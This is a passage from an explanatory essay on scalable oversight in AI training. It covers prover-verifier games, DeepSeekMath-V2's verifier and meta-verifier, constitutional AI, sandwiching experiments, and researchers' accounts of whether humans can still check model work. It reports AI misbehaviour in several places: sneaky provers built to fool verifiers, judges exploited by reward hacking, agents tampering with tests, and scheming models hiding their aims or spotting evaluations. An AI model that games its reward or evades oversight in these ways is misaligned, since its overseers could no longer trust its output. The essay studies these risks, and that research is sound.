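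- v, if v is positive and the solution suits the role (correct for helpful, incorrect for sneaky);
- −v, if v is positive and the solution doesn't suit the role;
- −1, if v is zero or negative.

A sneaky solution that scores 0.4 above average earns 0.4 if its answer is wrong and loses 0.4 if it is right. In the next round, a new verifier trains on a mixture that includes these solutions, so the old tricks work less well.

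After several rounds, contractors could judge the helpful prover's solutions as accurately as those of the model before training, and the solutions were correct much more often. The prover still solved fewer problems than a model trained for correctness alone, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. Training became unstable when the verifier had one ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, and a verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool. The researchers could not rule out poor settings as the cause.

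The sneaky prover resembles a dishonest debater, but the verifier receives only one solution at a time, with no reply to it. Kirchner and colleagues therefore consider the setup closer to consultancy than to debate. The reward also depends on an answer key, so this is a research use on problems that RLVR already covers.

In August 2025, press reports described an AI judge of much wider scope at OpenAI, a "universal verifier" that automatically rates answers, even on subjective tasks such as creative writing. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares to launch GPT-5, but big leaps are unlikely*, which draws on reporting by The Information, OpenAI increasingly relied on this system and used it for the model that had recently reached the gold standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

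These are journalists' claims. The nearest thing to an on-the-record statement in The Decoder's article is from OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek, who had suggested that this reinforcement learning system could become a basis for artificial general intelligence. His remark is about the system's promise and doesn't explain how the verifier works. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI names "safe-completions" as its latest approach to safety training, but that approach concerns disallowed content and doesn't confirm a verifier for stories or proofs. The Decoder's article is about GPT-5 but doesn't state that the universal verifier was used to train it. Use in a released model is therefore a plausible inference from a press report and shouldn't count as documented training use. Even if the account is accurate, using a model to score answers is RLAIF unless that model also has an opponent or some other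 help with its judgment.

### DeepSeekMath-V2

The Chinese company DeepSeek has published much more detail about a verifier than OpenAI has. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek trained a model to write mathematical proofs. Checking final answers doesn't help much here, because many proof problems have no final number, and a model can reach a correct number through faulty reasoning.

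Human experts first scored a sample of model-written proofs. They gave 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound proof with small gaps, and 0 to a fundamentally flawed one. The verifier learned to list a proof's problems and predict the score. Its reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s′ was its predicted score and s was the expert's.

This reward has a loophole. A verifier could give a bad proof the correct score of 0 and justify it with an error that isn't in the proof, and it would still earn full reward. Shao and colleagues closed the loophole with a second model, the meta-verifier, which checks whether the reported problems exist and justify the score. Experts graded a set of the verifier's analyses to provide the training data for it. The verifier's reward then became a product:

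R = R_format × R_score × R_meta.

R_format is 1 if the analysis follows the required layout, R_score is the reward for the predicted score, and R_meta is the meta-verifier's rating. An accurate score no longer receives any reward if the explanation for it is worthless.

The average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of its predicted scores did not change. The meta-verifier produced these ratings and part of the training reward, so some of the increase could come from the verifier learning to get high ratings from the meta-verifier rather than from better analyses.

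The verifier then set the reward for the model that writes proofs. That model also had to assess its own proof, with up to 76% of the reward coming from the proof and up to 24% from the assessment. If the proof contains a fatal error and the verifier gives it 0, an assessment that rates the proof as perfect earns nothing, while one that describes the error accurately and also gives the proof 0 earns 0.24. A correct proof with an accurate assessment earns 1. The model therefore gets more reward for reporting an error than for hiding it, but only if the verifier finds the error.

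As the proofs improved, their errors became harder for the experts to find. DeepSeek first ran the verifier several times on each new proof and showed the experts the problems it had reported. Checking a reported problem is easier than finding one, which is the same assumption behind Leike's second level. DeepSeek later automated this step too:

1. The verifier analyses a proof n times.
2. For each analysis that reports a problem, the meta-verifier checks the claim m times, and the majority decides whether the analysis is valid.
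3. If at least k valid analyses agree on the lowest score, that score becomes the label. If no reported problem survives the check, the label is 1. DeepSeek discards the remaining proofs or sends them to experts.

In the last two rounds of training, these automatic labels replaced human ones entirely. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with experts' judgments.

Mathematicians also graded the finished model's best proofs for competition problems. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, and the best human score that year was 90. These grades are good evidence that the reward taught the model to write valid proofs, though they don't show how much the meta-verifier contributed.

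Here the verifier was used in training, and the earlier rounds are the closest documented case to recursive reward modelling. An AI system helped people evaluate proofs, their scores trained the verifier, and the verifier trained the proof-writing model. If that counts as recursive reward modelling and DeepSeek counts as a frontier developer, this is a counterexample to the claim that no frontier developer has documented production use. The case is still narrow because it concerns a specialist model for mathematics, where experts can settle most disputes about a proof, and because people stopped evaluating proofs instead of using their AI assistants to judge a harder kind of task.

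DeepSeek's method is not debate, because the verifier earns its reward for matching a label, whether high or low, and not for defeating the proof-writer. The verifier was also not designed to be weaker than the proof-writer, since DeepSeek started each round's proof-writer from that round's verifier.

### Nvidia's "weak-to-strong alignment"

Nvidia has used the name of another proposal for a step in training its Nemotron-4 340B model. The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes "Iterative Weak-to-Strong Alignment", a procedure inspired by the work of Burns and colleagues at OpenAI. Its purpose is to improve the training data step by step:

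1. An existing model, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, generates training data.
2. Nvidia trains an early version of its own model on the data, and the result outperforms Mixtral.
3. This better model generates new data, which Nvidia uses to train a later version.

As in weak-to-strong training, a student learned from a weaker model's output and ended up better than its teacher. Like Burns and colleagues, Nvidia's engineers describe this as eliciting strong capabilities with weak supervision.

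Nvidia defined "weak" and "strong" by scores on a combination of evaluations, regardless of model size, so it could confirm that each new model was better before using it to generate the next batch of data. Burns and colleagues, by contrast, were studying a future in which the supervisor can't make that check.

Outperforming Mixtral is also weak evidence of how much of the performance gap was recovered. Without a ceiling for comparison, a large improvement might come from successful learning from weak data or from a much better base model.

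Nemotron-4 therefore counts as use in training, but the method used was one for generating data with models. It shows that a developer can benefit from a weaker model's output when good tests exist, but not whether anyone could rely on that output without such tests.

### Discussion at run time

Some systems have several AI agents discuss a question before giving the user an answer. Researchers have also called this "debate", but Elasky and colleagues distinguish it from the method of that name that OpenAI proposed in 2018. The agents typically answer in turn, read each other's answers and choose one by majority vote. The purpose is to answer the question more accurately, not to produce a reward for training. The agents have no particular reason to expose each other's errors, and if they are copies of one model with the same blind spot, they may agree on the same wrong answer.

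DeepSeekMath-V2 used the same kind of proof analysis in training, where it set the reward, and in a later search, where it helped select and improve proofs without updating the model. For the hardest competition problems, Shao and colleagues started the search with 64 candidate proofs and generated 64 analyses of each. The model then rewrote the best proofs to address the problems found, for up to 16 rounds. A developer's statement that its agents "check each other's work" could describe either use.

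A company could also train its next model to imitate the answers that emerge from these discussions. This would count as using them in training, but the training signal would come from the group's agreement. A judge who rewards the winner of an argument gives a different signal, because a lone dissenter can win.

### What developers took from each proposal

| Proposal | Component in use | Closest case | Left out |
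|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | A model that looks for flaws in an answer | The verifier in DeepSeekMath-V2 (training use) | An opponent rewarded for winning before a judge |
| Recursive reward modelling | AI help for people who label data | The earlier rounds of DeepSeekMath-V2 (training use); OpenAI's plan for CriticGPT (supporting use, if carried out) | Further levels, at which people judge harder tasks with the newly trained assistants |
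| Iterated amplification | Combined output from many runs of a model, used to train its successor | Automatic labels in DeepSeekMath-V2 (training use) | A person who splits the question and combines the answers |
| Weak-to-strong training | A stronger model that learns from a weaker one's output | Nemotron-4 340B (training use) | Reliance on that output where nobody can check the result |

The entry for iterated amplification is the loosest match. DeepSeek combined many runs of its verifier to produce labels that a single run could not reliably give, then trained the next verifier on them, but it does not present this procedure as amplification. The components in the table are also useful to a developer with no interest in supervising superhuman systems, because a critic finds bugs and automatic labels save experts' time.

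Developers mostly leave out the parts meant to keep the evaluation reliable when people can no longer check it. In debate, that is the opponent's incentive to attack a false answer. Some evidence suggests that a developer who only wants better verdicts loses little by using a critique without the rest of the debate. Elasky and colleagues found that a single independent critique gave the judge most of the benefit, and that further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. However, they tested fixed models and did not examine whether rebuttals matter once training rewards a model for persuading the judge.

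## Whether constitutional AI and RLAIF count as scalable oversight

Researchers disagree about whether training on an AI judge's verdicts counts as scalable oversight, partly because the term has two definitions. If it does count, developers adopted scalable oversight early, and the only question is why they stopped at such a simple form of it.

### Limited time and limited ability

In the older definition, from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), scalable oversight means making the most of a "limited oversight budget" when the evaluator can recognise a good result but can't check often enough. The paper gives the example of a robot that cleans an office. Its designers want a result that would satisfy the user after a few hours of close inspection, but nobody can spend hours on every training attempt. The robot therefore learns from signs that are quicker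 to check, such as whether any dirt is visible, and it can satisfy those by hiding the mess under a rug.

The later definition concerns ability. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) describes the problem as supervising systems that "potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task at hand". More time may not help a supervisor who doesn't know enough to see that an answer is wrong.

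Both definitions of scalable oversight remain in use. In *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values*, Mai, Kaczér and colleagues (2025) note that many researchers use the term for the difficulty of providing human oversight efficiently, but they use it for the alignment of superhuman AI. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) treats the two as stages, with oversight being a matter of data and effort for now and of safety once people can't tell whether a system is deceiving them. Efficiency may remain a problem as models improve. Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of AI output could overwhelm human oversight long before any of it is beyond experts' understanding.

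*The Oversight Game* (2025) and *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) both define scalable oversight as the problem of supervising AI that may be more capable than its evaluators. But both also list constitutional AI among the relevant work, because written principles can replace some continuous human judgment. That saves labour, but it doesn't show that the AI judge gets right what people would get wrong. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes constitutional AI and RLAIF as changes in the source of the labels, whereas scalable oversight "operates one level up" and concerns whether people and models together can supervise problems that people handle badly alone.

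Constitutional AI fits the 2016 definition well. Crowd workers could compare two answers to a harmful request, but with written principles Anthropic did not need to collect those comparisons in bulk. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had already listed a similar approach, distant supervision, and mentioned a system whose users write rules that each generate many weak labels.

Ordinary RLHF fits the 2016 definition too. Another approach on the same list is to train a model to predict the reward and use its predictions where no human evaluation exists, which is what a reward model does. Bai and colleagues say RLHF had taken a step towards scaled supervision, since its reward comes from a model. A definition this broad doesn't distinguish the proposals of 2018 from RLHF, the method they were meant to improve on.

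The 2022 definition is harder to apply because it describes a problem, and researchers can design a method for a problem without solving it. Constitutional AI qualifies if judged by its aims. Bai and colleagues list scaling supervision as their first motive and say that developers need methods now for overseeing systems that match or exceed people. They add that the supervisor's capability must keep pace with that of the model it supervises, and that the supervisor must stay aligned with the developers' goals. Constitutional AI guarantees neither, because the judge's capability is limited to that of the model the developer picks, and its alignment depends on its earlier training.

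### Reasons to count it

In constitutional AI, a model makes every individual harmlessness judgment, but people choose the principles it applies. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) points out that these principles are specific enough to carry some of the designers' own preferences into the labels. People have much the same role in Google DeepMind's version of debate. In a post about their experiments, Kenton and colleagues write that people would not evaluate outputs directly but would design the rules of the debate, audit the results and revise the protocol. Anyone who excludes constitutional AI from scalable oversight because no person judges the answers would have to exclude this form of debate as well.

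The first stage of constitutional AI also resembles one cycle of amplification. In both, a slow process (critique and revision, in constitutional AI) produces a better answer than the model gives at first, and training then teaches a model to give that answer directly. Bai and colleagues cite amplification and debate as proposals for scaling supervision.

Constitutional AI resembles amplification only loosely, though. Amplification splits a question into smaller ones so that a person can answer something otherwise out of reach, while constitutional AI has a model critique and revise a whole reply. The critiques often add little. In one published example, a user asks how to steal from a grocery store. By the second revision the reply mentions that stealing is illegal, yet the third critique is that it should mention this. Large models revised about as well without any critique, so the improvement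 probably came mostly from asking a model to do something it already could.

### Reasons not to count it

AI judges tend to make consistent mistakes, and the policy learns them. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes human feedback as noisy with little bias, and AI feedback as the reverse. Suppose labellers choose the worse answer at random in three comparisons out of ten. With enough comparisons, the better kind of answer is still preferred overall. But if an AI judge always prefers an answer that cites a source, whether or not the source exists, more labels from it will reinforce the policy's tendency to invent sources.

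The same paper relays a criticism that many of RLAIF's reported gains may come from using a much stronger model as the judge. If so, those results show a strong model improving a weaker one, whereas scalable oversight requires a weaker supervisor to oversee a stronger model.

Kenton and colleagues go further and hypothesise that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find its flaws unless something prevents this. They base this on mathematics experiments in which every policy trained directly on the judge's scores learned to exploit the judge. Plain RLAIF is the baseline they compare debate against. Their list of scalable oversight proposals includes debate, amplification, recursive reward modelling and weak-to-strong generalisation, but not RLAIF. An AI judge sets the reward in both the baseline and the debates, so the difference is whether the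 judge gets help.

In constitutional AI, the judge reads two answers and a principle. If both answers contain an error that the judge doesn't notice, no other participant is rewarded for pointing it out. Bai and colleagues let the judge reason step by step, which made larger models noticeably more accurate. But the reasoning is still limited to points that occur to the judge, whereas a debate opponent is rewarded for finding what the judge has missed.

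The published uses also mostly concern behaviour that people could have labelled themselves. Bai and colleagues tested AI judgment on 438 comparisons for which Anthropic researchers had already chosen the better answer. They also tested whether models could identify harmful conversations, using 254 that a crowd worker and an independent reviewer had each rated at either end of the scale. Success on these tests supports using an AI judge instead of people in clear cases.

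This last objection has weakened as AI systems take on longer tasks. Kenton and colleagues note that a single attempt at an agentic task can run to millions of tokens, too many for a person to read in time to set a reward. An AI judge then supervises work that nobody else is checking. But this only addresses a shortage of reading time, which was the problem as framed in 2016. It gives no reason to trust the judge on points that a careful human reader would also get wrong.

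### A test, and the sandwiching experiment

Testing whether a procedure lets a supervisor judge correctly what it would misjudge alone is more useful than arguing about labels and intentions. This requires cases with known answers and the supervisor's verdicts with and without the procedure. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* explains that the unaided verdict matters because a judge may already know the answer, perhaps from its training data. High accuracy after a debate would then not show that the debate helped. A method can also pass with one supervisor and fail with another. In one comparison from that paper, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.85% to 90.40%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.26% to 78.95%, though that fall could be chance (p = .068).

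Whether plain RLAIF passes depends on who counts as the supervisor. If the supervisor is the AI judge, RLAIF can't pass, because the procedure is just the judge working alone. If the supervisor is the person who wrote the principles, RLAIF might pass. Someone who can't recognise a dangerous dose could still write sensible principles for medical advice, and a model that knows more medicine could apply them correctly.

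Ajeya Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, proposed work of this kind, which became known as sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of two groups of people. Her example is health advice from GPT-3, which had absorbed far more medical text than a layperson but by default imitated a random internet user. As Bowman and colleagues set out the design, it has three steps:

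1. Non-experts try to make the model do the task reliably, with any oversight method they like but no help from experts. Cotra endorsed the requirement that experts, and any data from them, be absent from training.
2. Once the non-experts believe they have succeeded, experts evaluate the model and compare it with one trained under their own supervision.
3. The researchers revise the oversight method and repeat the process, until non-experts can get it right on the first attempt.

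The experts are there to catch mistakes during the research. No one could do this for a model that outperforms every expert, so the method would have to be trustworthy without them.

Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version with ten hired participants, five for each of two tasks. One task was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions that often need specialist knowledge. The other was QuALITY, a set of questions about short stories of roughly 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes for each QuALITY question, not enough time to read the story. They could chat freely with a 52-billion-parameter assistant that often made mistakes.

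| Who answered | MMLU, correct | QuALITY, correct |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Combined vote of four people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

Comparing the participants with the model alone matters as much as comparing them with unaided people, because the participants would have beaten their unaided scores by simply copying the assistant, without supervising anything. Instead, they questioned the assistant and learned on MMLU to trust its facts but distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. On QuALITY, they asked it for quotations they could find in the text.

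Their confidence rose faster than it should have. When the combined vote on an MMLU question reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time. A supervisor this overconfident would pass on wrong labels without marking them as doubtful.

The experiment was also easier than a full sandwiching test. The participants never trained the model, and they saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which strategies worked. Bowman and colleagues excluded one person from each group for scoring far above the others unaided, which preserved the gap in ability but made it harder to see cases where the model didn't help. They call the chat method a trivial baseline and don't think the results justify relying on it for more capable systems.

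Whether constitutional AI would pass a sandwiching experiment is unknown. Bai and colleagues didn't run one. Crowd workers judged their finished models, with no experts to catch errors that an ordinary reader would miss. *A Comparative Analysis on Ethical Benchmarking in Large Language Models* (2024) lists weak-to-strong generalisation and model-written evaluations as methods that researchers have assessed by sandwiching, but doesn't mention constitutional AI.

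In one of Anthropic's results, the AI judge corrected the earlier crowd workers' preference for evasive answers. This doesn't demonstrate scalable oversight, because those workers lacked the right instructions, not the ability to judge. In a proper test, laypeople could write a constitution for medical advice, an AI judge could use it to label answers, and doctors could compare a model trained on those labels with one trained on doctors' labels.

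### What each definition implies for the adoption record

On the 2016 definition, developers adopted scalable oversight early and almost everywhere. InstructGPT's reward model generalised from a limited set of human rankings in 2022, and Anthropic documented constitutional AI in Claude 3, released in 2024. Bodkin and colleagues' statement that there is no documented production use would then be false. The open question would be why developers used these methods, and not debate, to reduce the amount of human judgment they needed.

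Under the 2022 definition, constitutional AI counts as an early attempt at scalable oversight if a method only has to be designed for the problem, and Anthropic put it into production. If a method must also have helped a supervisor judge correctly what it would otherwise have misjudged, no result shows that constitutional AI qualifies, and its use in Claude isn't evidence that anyone has adopted scalable oversight. By that stricter standard, Bodkin and colleagues' statement holds, with DeepSeek's mathematics verifier as the most likely exception. Debate doesn't clearly meet the standard either, since it has helped some judges and not others. Developers may have passed over debate because it was unproven, though they had accepted AI feedback without requiring the same proof.

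## What company researchers say about whether people can still check the work

In 2024 Google released Gemini 1.5, which could take in more than a million tokens of text at once, roughly the length of seven or eight novels. Google reported that it had trained the model with RLHF. That year Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI alignment, asked whether it was good or bad news that companies were building abilities people would find hard to supervise, yet weren't using debate or iterated amplification.

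Wei Dai saw two possible explanations for why companies hadn't adopted scalable oversight. The hopeful one was that RLHF still worked well enough. In that case, labellers probably compared answers about long texts they already knew, since reading a new million-token text for every comparison would cost too much, and the model then behaved well on texts that nobody had checked. The pessimistic explanation was that companies hadn't taken alignment seriously enough to invest in scalable oversight, or that the methods were unworkable or too expensive.

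One respondent leaned towards the hopeful reading and guessed that training currently depended on generalisation from cases people could check to cases they couldn't, but added that this would cause serious trouble with a scheming model, meaning one that behaves well to hide other aims. Another suggested that a few thousand very careful labels might be enough for long texts, and that anyone who spent hours on a single label would probably ask a language model for help, which would already be close to recursive reward modelling.

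Wei Dai was less confident in generalisation because someone who had worked on early RLHF for Gemini said that developers had to keep collecting preferences and retraining the reward model, or the policy would learn to exploit it. A further reply objected that this was a separate problem. Because training searches for a reward model's errors, a policy may exploit them even if the reward model generalises well to ordinary new cases.

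Much of this was guesswork about Google's procedure. Researchers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since given first-hand accounts of how far people can still follow what their models do.

### Anthropic's account

Hubinger (2025), who works on alignment at Anthropic, adapted *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* from a document he had written for colleagues there. He argues that supervising a system less capable than yourself shouldn't be very hard, because you can read the transcript of what it wrote and did, notice a problem, change the training and look again. This stops working when the model's actions are too complex to understand and its faults too subtle to catch.

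Evan Hubinger writes that developers have "not really" reached that point, and that people can still understand current models by reviewing their work directly. He says some transcripts are so long that a model's help is very useful, but he attributes this to the amount of work the model does, not its difficulty.

Hubinger also says that Anthropic's production alignment training "relies a lot on human iteration and review", which he expects to become a problem as outputs grow more sophisticated. A reader argued in the comments that developers could use each trusted model to supervise a slightly more capable successor. Hubinger agreed that this was the main hope, but said he knew first-hand that Anthropic still relied extensively on people to catch alignment problems and was "very much not there yet".

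People can do the review Hubinger describes without setting any rewards. They can look for misbehaviour in a trained model and then change the data or the training tasks, while an AI judge scores the individual answers. Anthropic was using AI feedback for Claude Opus 4.5 at the time, so his statement is evidence that people supervised the training process, but it doesn't show how many of the rewards came from them.

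Hubinger gives another possible reason scalable oversight has stayed in research. He thinks models are only now becoming capable enough to get many of the ideas "off the ground". A method that relies on AI assistants needs assistants that can give useful help. In earlier years, Anthropic may therefore have had little need for these methods and no good way to use them.

Jan Leike, also at Anthropic, took a similar view in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026). He writes that alignment research is still "on easy mode" because researchers can read and understand what models produce. They depend on this when they make synthetic training data, read transcripts and evaluate progress. Once people no longer understand a model's actions on many tasks, he expects the work to feel like raising a score on a test that researchers can't look at and don't fully trust.

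In the same post, Leike lists research work that Claude took over during 2025, including most of the transcript reading. People at Anthropic can still read the transcripts, and this division of work is compatible with Hubinger's account if they concentrate on the cases that a model flags. But their review then depends on the model's selection, because a transcript that Claude wrongly passes as harmless may never reach a person.

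Leike also reports that Anthropic tried to prepare for harder tasks by focusing its scalable oversight research on hard fuzzy tasks for a good part of 2025, but made little progress. He says the team doesn't really know why. Its best guess is that the fuzzy tasks it has labels for don't benefit from reasoning, so techniques that add reasoning don't help.

Researchers might, for example, test the methods on short stories that people have rated for quality. If an AI judge's first impression matches those ratings as often as its considered opinion does, a critique or debate won't help it. Careful thought probably does help in choosing between two research plans, but there may be no reliable record of which plan was better, so the researchers couldn't measure an improvement. If Leike's guess is right, the poor results are weak evidence of how well the methods would work on the tasks that most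 need them.

Anthropic's researchers believed that people could still check the work, but they spent much of a year on methods for the time when people couldn't. If those methods had clearly improved judgments on fuzzy tasks, Anthropic would have had a reason to try them in production early. Weak results therefore probably helped keep the methods out of production, along with the lack of pressing need while people could still check the work.

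There is less evidence from OpenAI. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (Windows on Theory, 2026), Boaz Barak of OpenAI gives his intuition that models have become more aligned on several measures as they have become more capable, though not by enough to match the higher stakes. This suggests that existing methods haven't failed, but it doesn't show that people can still check a model's hardest work, because a model can score better on such measures even if they can't.

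### Google DeepMind's account

Rohin Shah, who heads artificial general intelligence safety and alignment work at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours that he first became worried about misalignment because people might struggle to follow the arguments of superhuman models, or because models might reason in ways too alien to monitor. He added that this is "basically not true of current AI systems", meaning those of late 2025. The interview was recorded on 4 December 2025 and published in June 2026, and Shah was speaking for himself, not for Google.

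Shah considers success with today's models weak evidence about how developers will cope later, because they haven't yet faced the problems that worried him. Hubinger makes much the same argument. Both use the claim that people can still follow the models to warn against overconfidence.

By contrast, Kenton and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, wrote in August 2026 that it is "hopelessly impractical to get fast human judgements" for agent runs of millions of tokens. They expect AI judges to become increasingly important in frontier training, and human review to become even less practical as models use more computation per task.

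They also think nearly all tasks, not just long agent runs, have some fuzzy element, including the programming tasks that developers treat as checkable. Tests can show that code runs correctly, but someone or something still has to judge whether other programmers could maintain it, or whether the agent passed by tampering with the tests.

### Three meanings of "checkable"

Shah and his colleagues at Google DeepMind can both be right, because "people can check the work" has at least three meanings:

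- *Checkable in principle:* a competent person with enough time could tell whether the work is good.
- *Affordable at training volume:* people could check as many outputs as training requires, as quickly as it requires them.
- *Actually checked:* somebody does it.

Suppose an agent spends a million tokens repairing a large program. That is about 750,000 words, or 50 hours of reading at 250 words a minute. A good engineer might understand every step, so a person could in principle check the run. But InstructGPT's reinforcement learning used about 31,000 prompts. If each prompt produced one run of this length, reading every run once would take about 1.5 million hours. A reviewer could save time by skipping repetitive parts or looking mainly at the finished program, but some of the agent's steps would then go unchecked.

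| Speaker | Date | Claim | Meaning of "checkable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei Dai | 2024 | Reading a new million-token text for each comparison would cost too much | Affordable at training volume |
| Hubinger | November 2025 | Direct review is enough to understand current models | In principle |
| Hubinger | November 2025 | Anthropic relies extensively on people to catch alignment problems | Actually checked |
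| Shah, to 80,000 Hours | December 2025 | Current models don't yet reason beyond what people can follow | In principle |
| Leike, in *Alignment is not solved* | January 2026 | Researchers can read and understand models' outputs | In principle |
| Leike, in *Alignment is not solved* | January 2026 | Claude does most of the transcript reading | Actually checked, mostly by a model |
| Kenton and colleagues | August 2026 | Fast human verdicts on very long runs are impractical | Affordable at training volume |

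The researchers in the table disagree less than their quotations suggest. None of them claims that people can feasibly judge every long run during training, or that experts with unlimited time would fail to understand today's models. Some of the remaining disagreement may be due to timing, because Hubinger, Shah and Leike were all speaking before the agents of mid-2026 existed.

RLHF, however, has only ever required people to check a sample of the work. A developer could pay experts to study a small number of long runs and train a reward model on their conclusions, much as one of the replies to Wei Dai proposed. Kenton and colleagues mention a reward model trained on human feedback as an alternative to an AI judge. The approach works only if the reward model scores new runs as the experts would. That could be difficult when the outcome depends on one bad step among thousands and the experts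 have studied few examples.

Fuzzy judgments also make the work harder to check because they occur throughout a long task. A reader commenting on *Alignment is not solved* gives the example of a model that writes a new code base for a research project. The model has to decide how to structure the code so that people can read it, what to plot, and which patterns in the results are worth reporting. An expert could question any of these choices, but double-checking them all would be impractical. The reader is responding to Leike's hope that developers can find ways around the fuzzy parts of research, and argues that those parts are too widespread to isolate.

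Leike is more optimistic about research on alignment itself. He expects people to be able to read and understand the work of a human-level AI researcher, because the subject is their own field. That would make any given result checkable in principle, but if thousands of such researchers worked at once, people might still leave most of the results unread.

### Does adoption follow need?

If scalable oversight stayed out of production training because people can still check the work, developers should adopt it as tasks become too hard for people to check. Leike predicted in 2023 that RLHF should start to fail at some point, because AI progress lets models do harder tasks but doesn't help people reliably evaluate harder ones. In another talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, he said that fuzzy questions, such as which of two replies is less offensive, were still easy enough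 that developers could pay people to answer them, though he expected that to end eventually.

If "check" means check in principle, the testimony suggests that people could still check the work in January 2026. Developers had no need for debate, and they didn't use it. This fits the explanation that debate stayed out of production training because it wasn't needed yet, but doesn't test it, since unfinished theory, high costs or small gains would have led to the same result. A test requires a period in which people can't check the work.

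People do seem unable to check the work of 2026's long-running agents at the volume training requires, at least for runs of the length that Kenton and colleagues describe. Developers responded to the shortage of human reading time by having models do more of the reading. Shah said in December 2025 that language models were already used "quite a lot" to rate other models' responses and conduct evaluations. A month later, Claude was reading most of the transcripts at Anthropic. Neither statement establishes what set the rewards for a released agent.

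An AI judge working alone saves as much human time as a debate does and is simpler to run, so a developer who only lacks people to read transcripts has no particular reason to add an opposing debater. Debate becomes attractive when the developer distrusts the judge's verdicts enough to take on extra work to improve them. Visible reward hacking might create that distrust, but long transcripts alone don't.

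Shah's comments on a different method, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA), suggest the same conclusion. MONA aims to prevent reward hacks that take more than one step, such as an agent writing tests that are easy to pass and then writing poor code that passes them. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for passing reinforces the decision to write easy tests. MONA rewards each step separately, according to how promising an overseer finds it at that point, so the agent has no incentive to set up a later hack.

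Wiblin asked whether companies might use MONA for frontier models. Shah thought it plausible, but said MONA matters only once companies apply reinforcement learning to long, multi-step tasks, which had only really started that year. He also said it wasn't clear how big a problem reward hacking was. If it did become a big problem, he thought companies might well have reason to use MONA already. He described his team as preparing for problems it expected between three months and five years ahead, rather than trying to solve everything superintelligence might bring. A company that works this way could study debate for years and put it into production only after relying on unaided judges had caused noticeable trouble.

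The early history of AI feedback is also evidence that companies don't adopt training methods mainly out of need. Anthropic adopted AI labels because they were convenient, while crowd workers could still do the task. If debate had offered a similar practical advantage, companies wouldn't have kept it out of production training just because people could still check the work.

Lack of need explains why no developer has been forced to adopt debate or amplification, but not why developers preferred an unaided AI judge once people ran short of time. A clearer test would be a developer reporting that experts could no longer tell good work from bad on tasks used in training. If that developer still relied on an unaided judge, lack of need would no longer explain its choice.

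### How far to trust the witnesses

Hubinger and Leike both work for Anthropic, and Hubinger thanks Leike, among 19 people, for discussions and comments on his text. Their agreement that current models remain understandable should therefore count as roughly one account, with Shah's from Google DeepMind as a second.

Anthropic benefits if the public believes that people can supervise its models, which is a reason for caution about Hubinger's claim. But he wrote the original document for colleagues, many of whom could have spotted a false description of the company's practice. The claim is also inconvenient for him, because he argues that alignment may be very hard yet concedes that developers haven't yet met the hard part of supervision. Leike's report of little progress on fuzzy tasks deserves similar credit, since it reflects badly on research he has promoted for years.

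Kenton and colleagues are developing debate, so they have something to gain if human judgment looks impractical. That is little reason to doubt their claim that some agent runs reach millions of tokens, because anyone who operates such an agent can count them. Their forecast that AI judges will become central to frontier training deserves more caution, because the case for debate depends on it.

None of the statements includes a rate, such as the share of transcripts that a person at Anthropic reads or how often a second reviewer finds a fault that the first one missed. The missing rates matter because a reviewer can understand a text and still misjudge it. Referees understood many of the psychology papers whose results later failed to replicate, and other researchers spent years building on some of those results.

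Hubinger's evidence has a related weakness, because it includes only the misaligned behaviour that reviewers were able to detect. He notes that all the cases found so far have been easy to recognise, often because the model's intentions appeared in its written reasoning. A reviewer who missed a subtle fault would not know it, and would still sincerely describe the model as understandable. Hubinger expects later models to hide misalignment better and sees early signs that models are improving at telling when they are being tested.

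## Ordinary RLHF as supervision by weaker evaluators

People who rate a model's answers often know less about the subject than the model does. A contractor who ranks two explanations of a drug interaction may have no medical training, while the model has learned from a great deal of medical text. In Bowman and colleagues' experiment, the model working alone beat unaided people on exam questions. If weak-to-strong training means training a stronger model on a weaker supervisor's labels, developers arguably practise it whenever they run RLHF on such subjects. *A statistical framework for weak-to-strong generalization* explicitly treats aligning stronger models using weaker human feedback as a case of the weak-to-strong problem.

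Trained models outperform their labellers on many tasks, but that alone is little evidence that RLHF works as weak-to-strong training. For that, some of the labels have to be wrong, and the trained model has to do better than the labels. Someone who can't write a sorting program can still run two of them and see which one sorts correctly. A model trained on such labels may become a better programmer than the labeller even though every label was right. The model may also owe its skill to pretraining, or to RLVR, in which a program checks the answers.

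### A thousand comparisons with 200 errors

Suppose a developer collects 1,000 comparisons of medical answers, each between a correct answer and an incorrect one. In every pair, one answer sounds confident and the other hedges. The confident answer is correct in 800 pairs and wrong in 200. The labellers make mistakes in 20% of the comparisons.

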